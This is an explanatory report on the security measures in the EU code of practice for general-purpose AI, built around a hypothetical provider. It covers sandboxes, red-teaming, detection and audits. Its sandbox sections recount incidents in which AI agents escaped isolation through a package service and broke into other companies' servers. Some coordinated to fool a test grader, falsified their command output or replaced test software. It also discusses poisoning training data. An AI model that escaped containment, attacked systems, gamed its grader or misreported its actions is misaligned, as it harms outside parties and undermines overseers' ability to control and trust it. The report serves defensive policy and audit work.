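A check at hiring can't detect a theft that begins years later. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the American indictment of 2024, he began copying confidential files about its AI supercomputers in 2022 and took more than 500 over about a year. The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China. Training could have taught that colleague to refuse, and an integrity test that asked staff to scan someone else's badge could have shown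 Google whether they would refuse.

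## Guarding against theft or sabotage by the model itself

The Code also counts AI models as insiders, but the background checks used for employees don't work on models. Part 4.4 of Appendix 4 therefore requires protection against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" and adds two technical measures: sandboxes around models, to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights (point 3), and checks of training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage (point 4).

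The Code requires safeguards against theft or sabotage by the model itself, whereas security rules usually treat software as something an attacker damages or misuses. The Code's approach makes sense for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, because companies often give them passwords, files and internal tools, as they would an employee.

| Event | Where the weights are afterwards | Listed measure in part 4.4 |
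|---|---|---|
| A model copies out its own weights | Outside secure storage | Sandboxes around models |
| A model breaks into other systems | Still in place | None specifically |
| A model or a person corrupts another model's training | Still in place, but the other model may be unsafe | Checks of training data |

Samwald and colleagues define self-exfiltration broadly, as "access or transfer" of the weights "or associated assets" from secure storage. A model that opened its own weights file without sending it anywhere would arguably meet that definition. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration, to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved.

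### How a sandbox works

An agent's weights usually sit on one machine while its commands run on another:

1. The model, running on a GPU server, writes a command, such as an instruction to test a program.
2. A control program passes the command to a sandbox, which should contain only the files and tools needed for the task.
3. The sandbox runs the command and returns the result to the model.
4. The provider wipes the sandbox when the task ends.

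To steal its own weights, the model would have to escape the sandbox, reach the servers that store the weights, obtain a key and send out a very large file. Encryption, attestation and output limits can still protect the weights if the sandbox fails.

The Code gives virtual machines and "code execution isolation" as examples of sandboxes. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. A container is lighter and faster, but it shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a single flaw in that core can let a program escape the container.

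The sandbox's other weak point is its connections to outside services. An agent that writes software needs to download packages of existing code, and one that does research needs to read web pages. The agent might be able to escape through any service that supplies them.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with OpenAI agents running in sandboxes that had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Agents also gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI. The company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

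OpenAI's account of the break-in doesn't describe any theft of model weights. The independent review for the evaluation group METR didn't cover the extent of the breach, so it doesn't establish whether any weights were stolen.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came eleven days later, on 19 July. Under the 10 GB daily cap discussed above, an attacker could take 110 GB in eleven days, which is most of the 125 GB that Veldmark's 2 TB model would occupy after 16-fold compression.

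Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the evaluation but advised no need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that someone had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

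The sandboxes also failed to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Providers should therefore expect more attempts to get around a sandbox when they set tasks that may be impossible.

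Some agents also falsified the output of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it small-scale. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records, but a log is poor evidence if the agent can change what goes into it.

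### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment because they already had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they didn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

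The six runs led to three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had considered that this might be a real attack but concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

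Anthropic states that no model copied itself out and that the test systems had no access to its sensitive internal systems. The incidents are therefore evidence of poor containment, but not of danger to the weights.

The incidents are also evidence of poor detection. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July. The office of US Representative Casar argued in a letter that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

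A sandbox also offers little protection if the provider opens it on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. Such a test needs limits on which sites the model can reach and what it can do there.

### What the companies changed

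Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and that Anthropic paused some for several weeks. OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with separate layers of network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster.

OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. As of its August report, OpenAI was still building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached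 Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic announced changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic later added a test with a deliberate configuration error and no permitted solution, to see whether a model goes beyond what it is allowed to do when it gets stuck.

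### What "sandboxes around models" leaves out

The tests at both companies took place in environments that were meant to be isolated, so an inspector who checked only whether a sandbox existed would have recorded the measure as met. The protection failed in the network routes, supporting services, communication between sandboxes and alerts, none of which the listed measure mentions.

A signatory could argue that it had achieved the objective, which is only to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. Commitment 6 addresses unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, and a model that attacks another company while its own weights stay in place doesn't fit easily under any of these. "Unauthorised access" more naturally means access to the provider's model than a model's access to someone else's server.

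The word "hostile" in the definition of insider threats raises a similar doubt, since agents that cheat on a test may mean no harm. But accidental leakage also counts as an insider threat, so the drafters evidently cared about results as well as motives. A signatory would be unwise to rely on either argument, because an agent that can take over a cluster may also reach the weights or keys stored there. Even if Commitment 6 doesn't cover attacks on other companies, the signatory must still keep the risks of cyber offence and loss of control acceptable under Commitment 4.

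### Checking training data for tampering

Point (4) concerns sabotage of a model's training and use. The simplest way for a provider to check its training data is to calculate a digital fingerprint of each file when approving it and again just before training. If someone has changed the file in between, the fingerprints won't match. This check can't reveal anything harmful that was already in the file when the provider approved it.

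Checking the data by reading it is much harder, because a small amount of tampering can be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. If Veldmark has 100 million training documents, 250 of which are harmful, and reads 100,000 at random, it has a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 (1 − 0.999^250), and the reader would still have to recognise it. Records of where each document came from can narrow the search, especially if other AI models wrote some of the data.

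Training can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with the data. OpenAI found that training had rewarded one agent for copying a hidden answer, which made similar cheating more likely. Some of the agents in the July incident had trained while an earlier unauthorised message board existed, and they later created a new one. Checking the training files would not have revealed either problem, so a provider also has to review what its training rewards.

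The listed measure also doesn't cover software. One of OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted piece of test software in a shared store with its own version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran it. Veldmark should fingerprint its training code, scoring programs and software packages as well as its data, because the objective covers sabotage of both training and use.

### Alignment or security

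Whether any of this belongs in a security chapter is debatable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security (protecting models against theft, sabotage or manipulation) separately from alignment (ensuring that models don't cause harm themselves). On this view, the best protection is a model that stays within bounds even when it finds a security gap. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products.

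The opposing view is that a security team should treat a capable agent like an untrusted employee, giving it as little access as possible and monitoring what it does. The team then doesn't have to predict the model's behavior, which is hard to do correctly. Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

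The security view is more convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities, because providers switch off many of a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Rare misbehaviour also matters more when many agents are running. If a hundredfold reduction in misbehaviour had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have attacked. An agent that finds a way out can also share it with the rest.

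The comparison with an employee has limits. Dismissal and prosecution don't deter a model, and no employee can work as 1,200 copies at once. However, a provider can monitor everything an agent writes, and most of the legal limits on monitoring staff don't apply.

Keeping alignment and security apart can cause failures. OpenAI's responders saw the June alert, but the leaders of incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. The company is now adding misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan so that alignment and security staff handle such cases together.

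### Questions to ask about a sandbox

A reviewer from the AI Office or an outside auditor could ask a provider:

- Which network routes lead out of the sandbox, including indirect ones through package services, caches and cloud accounts? Has anyone tried them from the inside, or is the answer based on a diagram?
- Who may change those routes? Could a program that takes over the sandbox or a supporting service change them too?
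- Which passwords and keys are inside? Do many sandboxes share the same ones?
- Can agents in different sandboxes leave files or messages for each other?
- If an agent takes over the host machine, can it reach any weights or the keys that decrypt them?
- What raises an alert, who receives it at night, and may that person stop the run without asking a manager?
- Where does the provider keep its logs, and can the agent alter what goes into them?
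- What can an agent do when its task is impossible? Can it report the problem and stop without losing marks?
- If an outside company runs the sandbox, who has checked its settings, and when?
- After a breach, what must the provider establish before it restarts the tests?

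## Testing the defences and watching for intruders

A provider can answer all of these questions well and still be wrong about its defences, as OpenAI was when it resumed its tests after rebuilding the package service. Part 4.5 of Appendix 4 therefore requires signatories to obtain assurance that their controls meet the Security Goal. Besides the staff integrity tests discussed above, it lists external reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, a channel for outsiders' reports, detection tools and a response team.

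### When a signatory needs outside reviewers

External security reviewers mainly read network designs, interview engineers and check a sample of systems against the company's rules. They might find that a backup of Veldmark 3 is missing from the register, or that a former employee can still log in. They are less likely to learn whether the controls would stop a determined attacker, who looks for combinations of small weaknesses that are not on any checklist.

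Samwald and colleagues call for outside validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and for regular reviews only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The signatory makes both judgements. A company with a weak security team may not know that the team is weak. The condition for outside validation also considers only expertise, but even a skilled team can overlook a flaw in a system it designed, or hesitate to tell the chief executive about it. The word "regular" sets no minimum frequency, so a review every four years would still be regular.

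Even with this wording, a signatory must obtain assurance, however good its own experts are. If it doesn't use outside reviewers, it needs other convincing evidence.

To count as independent under the Code, a reviewer must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, which includes having contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest. An ordinary fee presumably doesn't create financial dependence, because otherwise no paid reviewer could qualify. A firm that earns 60% of its income from Veldmark would fail the test. Veldmark's cloud company may not depend on Veldmark at all, but the rule on conflicts of interest should exclude it because it would be reviewing its own buildings.

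Only the external reviews have to meet this test. A signatory's own employees may carry out the simulated attacks.

### Six weeks of work against 40 months

Red-teaming is a simulated attack in which skilled people try to break in with the company's permission. Point (2) requires "frequent" red-teaming to check who can get into the network and the buildings. AI companies also use the word for attempts to make a model give dangerous answers. Booth and Woolslayer report in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that their employer HackerOne, which sells security testing, supports Anthropic in exercises that uncover weaknesses in models. These exercises are useful for safety but don't fulfil point (2).

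The attacker described in the Code gives a rough idea of how large a test should be. It has ten professionals, "several months" and a budget of EUR 1 million. If "several months" means four, which is a fairly short reading, the team puts in 40 person-months. That leaves EUR 25,000 per person-month to cover pay, tools and servers.

Three testers working for two weeks put in about 1.4 person-months, which is 3.5% of the attacker's labour. Suppose Veldmark's defences are so weak that the attacker's full team of ten would have a 90% chance of reaching the weights, and that this chance builds up steadily with the work done. Testers with *m* person-months would then succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.1^(*m*/40). This gives the two-week test an 8% chance of success, so it would probably fail to show how weak the defences are.

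The last column below shows how much Veldmark learns from a test in which nobody gets in, assuming Veldmark initially thought its defences were equally likely to be this weak or to be unbeatable.

| Test | Person-months | Cost at EUR 25,000 each | Chance of exposing weak defences | Chance that the defences are weak if the testers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, two weeks | 1.4 | EUR 35,000 | 8% | 48% |
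| Three people, 12 weeks | 8.3 | EUR 208,000 | 38% | 38% |
| Ten people, four months | 40 | EUR 1 million | 90% | 9% |

Veldmark learns almost nothing from the two-week test. The formula probably overstates how much a short test reveals, because an attack happens in steps, and testers who spend both weeks trying to get a first password never try the key store. Testers also can't bribe or threaten anyone, as real attackers might.

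A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If three people reach the weights in two weeks, ten people with four months could too, so Veldmark has not met its goal. Short tests are therefore worth running, as long as nobody presents a clean result as proof that the goal has been met.

### Starting from inside the network

Few companies will pay for a full-scale simulated attack several times a year. Testers can make up for some of their limited time by starting with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. RAND's experts estimated that criminal groups have a better than 80% chance of tricking staff at a poorly defended company, so a provider loses little by assuming that attackers will get past this step.

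Suppose the attacker spends 20 of its 40 person-months studying the network and taking over an engineer's account, 12 getting from that account to the weights, and eight moving the file out unnoticed. Veldmark could give three testers an engineer's account and a network diagram for four months, matching the attacker's 12 person-months on the middle step. Two more testers could spend four months trying to move out a dummy file. The two tests would cost EUR 500,000, half the price of the full operation.

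If the testers reach the weights from an engineer's account, Veldmark can't excuse the result by pointing to its strong outer defences, because its Security Goal also covers engineers who turn against the company. If the testers fail, how much that shows depends on which account they started with. An engineer's account that can load model files tests the defences harder than a recruiter's account that can't, so the testers should have a say in which account they get.

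Veldmark can run such a test by putting a marker file on the same servers as the real weights, protected in the same way, and asking the testers to retrieve it. Nobody needs to see the weights themselves.

### What banks have to do

Large banks and some other financial firms must undergo much stricter tests under DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a "threat-led penetration test" of live systems at least every three years, unless the supervisor changes the interval. Firms that test with their own staff must hire outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use them.

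The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025):

1. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios, which typically takes about four weeks. The bank selects at least three.
2. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each. The bank's defenders don't know about the test.
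3. If the testers get stuck, the few employees who do know can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about a system.
4. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, testers and defenders replay it together.
5. The bank writes a plan that gives, for every finding, the root cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date and the people responsible.

The supervisor takes part throughout and finally attests that the bank followed the rules. The attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure.

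Even this procedure can involve far less effort than the Code's attacker would put in, since three people working for 12 weeks supply about a fifth of the attacker's 40 person-months. A bank's test is more useful than that figure suggests, because the testers get leg-ups, the test is kept secret and every finding is followed up. Secrecy matters most for detection, because defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

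The timetable would be too slow for AI. A bank that used all the time allowed would take nearly 14 months to get from the supervisor's first notice to its repair plan, even if the supervisor approved every document immediately. OpenAI's rise from High to Critical in hacking took seven months, and a three-year interval between tests would leave time for five such rises. "Frequent" in the Code should therefore mean more often than DORA requires. Veldmark could run one long test before each new risk tier, and a short one whenever it changes its storage or key systems.

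DORA also offers a way to test rented data centres. Several banks that use the same supplier can test it jointly, with one bank directing the test. AI providers that rent from the same cloud company could do the same, and the company might find one joint test easier to accept than a separate request from each customer.

A bank that runs a critical function on an AI provider's service may have to include that provider in its own security test. The test would focus on the bank's payments or customer data and might not cover the model weights at all.

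### Bounties and tips from strangers

A bug bounty pays members of the public for reporting security flaws. The Code's objective is to validate "network software integrity", but the listed measure covers only public-facing endpoints, such as websites and the interfaces that customers use. The public can't test the servers that store the weights, and Veldmark wouldn't want them to try. A bounty can therefore show that the public-facing endpoints are sound, but it provides hardly any evidence about the security of internal systems.

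The bug bounty programme must be "competitive", which could mean paying as much as other companies do or as much as a flaw is worth to an attacker. The attacker described in the Code could spend EUR 200,000 on one flaw and stay within budget, so a reward of EUR 5,000 will attract only people who wouldn't sell to criminals anyway.

A month without reports may mean that the software has few flaws or that nobody was looking. Overlap between researchers' reports helps to tell which. Suppose one researcher finds 12 flaws in Veldmark's login system, another finds ten, and six are the same. The second researcher found half of the first researcher's flaws, which suggests that ten flaws are about half of the total, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. If only two flaws had overlapped, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 still hidden. Both estimates are probably too low, because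 some flaws are hard for anyone to find.

Point (5) requires secure channels through which third parties can report problems. Signatories don't have to pay for reports, and the channels should cover more than software flaws. If a provider's AI agents attack a company's server, as happened to Hugging Face, the company needs to know whom to contact. The Code sets no deadline for replying to a report or fixing the problem. Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise, subject to conditions, not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for their testing or published findings. Point (5) contains no such promise to other people who report flaws, which may discourage some of them from reporting. Veldmark can promise in writing not to sue anyone who follows its rules, and it can test the channel by having a friend submit a report and timing the reply.

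### Detection tools and the people behind them

Point (6) requires detection tools "on all networks and devices". Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) software runs on a computer and records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. An Intrusion Detection System (IDS) usually looks for suspicious patterns in network traffic.

The Code says "and/or", so read literally, it requires only one kind of tool. A provider with only an IDS would have trouble with encrypted traffic, and one with only EDR would miss equipment that can't run the software, such as many network switches. The EDR management console needs protection as strong as the key store's, because an attacker who takes it over may be able to run commands on every device.

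A lack of alerts doesn't show that nobody has broken in, but Veldmark can stage thefts to test whether it would notice one. The output caps worked out earlier depend on its daily chance of noticing a slow theft. To estimate that chance, Veldmark could send out 20 dummy files on different occasions, each at 2.1 GB a day for up to 30 days, without telling the security team. Twenty trials would give only a rough estimate, but without them Veldmark would be guessing. If the team catches 16 of the files, the daily chance is about 5%, which is what a cap of 2.1 GB requires. If it catches only five, the chance is about 1%, and the cap should be 0.4 GB.

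The tools are useless if nobody reads the alerts. Suppose they produce 500 alerts a day and each takes an analyst 15 minutes to read. Six analysts working eight hours each can read 192, leaving 62% unread. If a real intrusion sets off three alerts and the analysts choose which to read at random, they miss all three 23% of the time. Veldmark could hire ten more analysts or, more sensibly, remove the rules that produce most of the false alarms and put any alert about the weights at the top of the list.

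Point (7) requires a security team that monitors EDR alerts and responds "in a timely and effective manner". It doesn't mention IDS alerts, but a provider that chose only an IDS should monitor its alerts anyway. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes more than four people (168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each), before allowing for holidays and illness.

Whether a response is "timely" depends on how long the model's weights take to send. OpenAI's targets for the most serious alerts allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to pause the work. At one gigabit per second, a half-terabyte copy of Veldmark 3 takes 67 minutes to send, so a team that took the full hour would stop it with seven minutes to spare. A 125 GB copy (the full 2 TB compressed 16-fold) would take only 17 minutes. To protect the weights, the system therefore has to cut the connection before people investigate.

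Responding quickly doesn't help if the responders misjudge what they find, as OpenAI's did with the June alert. Practice helps them judge better. The replay after a bank test is a good model because defenders learn which of the testers' steps they noticed but dismissed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine leading AI companies as a whole, with access to confidential information. They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions:

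| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, some internal documents, key staff | Feasible now; proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Several systems, internal safety and security documents, past incidents, staff from several departments | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Model internals and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
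| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough to detect active deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 would be a poor fit for part 4.5 because its auditors concentrate on one AI system and reach it mostly through an interface like the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues warn about "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its public product well but leaves its training infrastructure or stored weights exposed. An auditor who tested only the product could give such a company a good report. Brundage and colleagues also note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

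AAL-2 comes closer because it also covers company practices. But information security is only one of the proposal's four areas of risk, alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI. An AAL-2 audit could last four months but include only three weeks of work on security. A signatory that wanted to rely on such an audit would have to check how much of the work concerned the weights.

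The two lower levels are also better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception. That may be enough for most purposes, but the AI Office shouldn't treat a clean AAL-2 report as a substitute for its own powers to investigate.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit's findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Part 4.5 has no such rule, but Veldmark could adopt one by stating in each report which changes, such as a new key store or cloud region, would make the findings out of date.

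### What the companies have published

Public evidence about tests of network security is hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, public reporting on outside assessments was sparse and inconsistent. The assessments focused on what models can do, and comparatively few covered the controls around them. Two of the better examples they cite are METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released publicly. Neither review tested whether someone could steal model weights.

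Booth and Woolslayer name Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom as users of HackerOne's bounties but report no results for any of them. They also write that many of HackerOne's comments on the draft are reflected in the Code, which now calls for services that the company sells. HackerOne's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make bounties a bad idea.

Anthropic has reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell whether that figure is reassuring or alarming without knowing how many issues the company found, how serious they were and how long they stayed open.

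A provider could publish far more about its tests without giving an attacker much help. Veldmark might report that five outside testers spent 20 person-months attacking its storage and key systems from an engineer's account and found two serious flaws and nine minor ones, and that it fixed the serious flaws in 6 and 15 days. Customers and researchers could then judge how good the test was.

### Signs of a hollow programme

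A provider can carry out all the listed measures and still learn very little. An auditor might look for these signs:

- The tests exclude the training cluster because an interruption would cost too much. Banks have to test their critical systems while they are running, and a provider can schedule the riskiest steps between training runs.
- The same findings appear in two reports in a row, or the list of open findings has no names and dates.
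- The testers have found nothing serious for three years. The defences may be excellent, but it is more likely that the testers had too little time or access.
- The security team knows when each test will start.
- Detection tools run on every laptop but not on the servers that hold the weights. If the company owns 3,400 devices and the console lists 3,150, nobody is watching the other 250.
- Analysts close hundreds of alerts at once, or within seconds of opening them.
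- The bounty's rules exclude the login system and the customer interface, which are the parts most worth testing.

None of these breaks the wording of part 4.5 in an obvious way, except the gap in detection tools, where the Code says "all".

### Whether outside review should be compulsory

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own aircraft. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But their argument is especially strong for part 4.5, because the company decides whether it needs a reviewer and would have to pay for the review and deal with the results.

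The main objection to outside reviewers is that they give more people access to secrets. A good report on Veldmark's weaknesses would help a thief steal its weights, and it would be stored on the reviewer's computers as well as Veldmark's. The EU's rules for banks list outsiders' access to sensitive information among the risks that a bank must manage, and require testers to securely delete any passwords they obtain. The Code's background checks would probably apply to testers too, since someone whose job is to break into the weight storage "might reasonably obtain" access to it.

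This objection is a good reason to control how reviewers work, but a weak reason to have no reviewers. They don't need the weights, and they can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. Veldmark already trusts about 60 people with access to the weights. Five vetted reviewers who see only designs and test results add much less risk than five more engineers would, and finding one serious flaw could matter more than all the information they remember.

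A shortage of suitable firms is a more practical difficulty. Only a few companies develop systemic-risk models, so a security firm that specialises in serving them might earn most of its income from two or three customers. Under a strict reading of the Code, it might not count as independent. Financial auditing has had the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples. General security firms have more customers but are less likely to know how training clusters work.

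DORA's rule that every third test be external is a possible compromise, though a provider that tested every six months would then go 18 months between external tests. Tying external tests to capability would be better. A provider would need one before a model reached a tier at which theft could do much more harm, and could rely on its own team in between. The AI Office could move towards this without changing the Code, by treating internal expertise as "inadequate" whenever a Security Goal includes state attackers whose methods the provider's staff have never faced.

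## Using alternative measures and justifying them to the AI Office

Test results also help a provider that wants to replace a listed measure. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may deviate from any of the 25 listed measures if its alternative achieves the same objective. Samwald and colleagues mention the signatory's organisation and digital infrastructure only as examples of possible reasons, so a signatory may also deviate because a listed measure is expensive or out of date. It doesn't need permission in advance, but it has to justify the deviation to the AI Office.

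### What counts as a replacement

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how lawyers might interpret this rule. It covers only Commitment 8, on who manages risk inside a company, but it uses the usual methods of EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should keep its practical effect.

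The ordinary meaning already rules out some trade-offs. Alternatives must achieve the "respective" objectives, so stronger encryption can't make up for missing background checks.

The objectives differ in strictness. Seven are to prevent something, eight are to reduce a risk, and the other ten range from raising awareness to responding to attacks. On a literal reading, an alternative to encryption would have to prevent all unauthorised access to stored weights, which even encryption can't do. An alternative to email filtering would only have to reduce the risk of social engineering slightly.

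The Code's recitals suggest that an alternative should work at least as well as the listed measure against the attackers in the Security Goal. In them, signatories recognise that alternatives with "equal or superior" security outcomes and greater efficiency advance the state of the art. If any slight reduction in risk were enough, the listed measures would have little practical effect, though a signatory could object that Measure 6.2 doesn't require this comparison. Proportionality affects how much proof is reasonable, so a model that poses moderate risk needs a shorter justification than one that could help attack power grids.

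Measure 8.1 lists arrangements that create a presumption of compliance. Measure 6.2 has no such presumption, which confirms that the listed security measures alone may not be enough to comply.

Signatories may not identify some deviations as such. For instance, a signatory that decides confidential computing isn't "appropriate" can claim that it followed the text and has nothing to justify. Treating that decision as a deviation would be safer, since the objective still applies.

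### What goes into the Model Report

Under point (3) of Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security mitigations that the signatory has implemented;
- how they meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's;
- for each deviation, why the alternative achieves the objective.

Signatories need to give a separate justification only when they deviate from the listed measures. This gives them a reason to keep a listed measure that suits them badly, because switching to a better alternative means more paperwork.

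The Model Report must state the limitations of safety mitigations, but the Code has no matching requirement for security mitigations. Measure 7.2 partly fills this gap by requiring the signatory to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. If that case depends on a key store, a successful attack on the store is one of those conditions.

Measure 7.4 adds to the Model Report any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A signatory could keep a bad review out of it by signing a strict confidentiality agreement with the reviewer beforehand. The AI Office could still demand the review under Article 91, but only if it knew the review existed. Veldmark should write into each reviewer's contract that the AI Office may see the report.

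Small and medium-sized companies, and "small mid-caps" just above that size, may give less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary. They still have to identify and explain every deviation, and the concession doesn't allow weaker controls. Signatories of any size can refer to information they have already sent, so Veldmark needs to write its full justification for a shared system only once.

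### Deadlines, redactions and records

Providers submit these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding but need not describe the security mitigations, so the AI Office may not learn about a deviation until three weeks after launch.

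Signatories must send updates within five business days of confirming them. For their most capable models, they must also send one at least every six months unless, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. That exception can apply even if the model's security has changed. Suppose Veldmark replaces its key store a month after launch but doesn't change the model. If it believes the new store is just as good, it may have no duty to send an update, and the AI Office will still have a description of the old store. Veldmark can avoid this by reporting every new deviation when it occurs.

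A signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. Commercial secrecy isn't enough, because the AI Office has its own duty of confidentiality. The exception also covers non-European laws, so an American provider that built its defences with help from an intelligence agency might have to hide the controls meant to stop foreign states. The Code gives no guidance on how the AI Office should assess a redacted justification. The provider could at least identify the objective concerned, if the law allows.

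Besides the records of decisions and justifications mentioned earlier, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep certain documents for ten years after placing a model on the market, including a detailed description of safety mitigations. The list does not include an equivalent description of security mitigations, but Veldmark should keep its security evidence for ten years too, because it may otherwise be unable to defend an old decision.

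### What the public can see

Measure 10.2 requires public summaries of the Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary includes a high-level description of the security mitigations. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken these mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information, and doesn't have to list its deviations.

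The frameworks of three large signatories, discussed above, differ in what they reveal:

| Company | Which attackers | Use of RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its ASL-3 standard states which attackers it covers and which it leaves out | Roughly SL4 for the most dangerous capabilities, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Google DeepMind | Implied by the RAND level | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability |
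| OpenAI | No class of attacker named | None for its High or Critical ratings |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with other companies' because anyone can look up what SL3 means. Anthropic's has more detail about the attackers the company doesn't claim to stop. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's how strong an attack its controls should withstand. None of the three is organised around Appendix 4, so readers can't tell from them which listed measures a company has replaced.

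### A central key store in place of TPMs

Suppose Veldmark wants to keep its master keys in central hardware security modules. The Code instead lists storage on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip inside each computer that stores keys. The table compares Veldmark's justification with one that should fail.

| | Veldmark's justification | A justification that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit by any attacker in our Security Goal | Protect our encryption keys in line with best practice |
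| Substitute | Master keys stay in hardware modules at two sites. A server receives a data key only if it is in our register and its TPM proves that it started with approved software. Changing or exporting a master key takes two of six administrators. | Our cloud company's key management service |
| Reason | With TPMs alone, we would have to update 200 inference servers at every key change | TPMs do not suit our infrastructure |
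| Evidence | Design documents, settings at both sites, a year of request logs from Veldmark 2, an outside review | The cloud company's security certificate |
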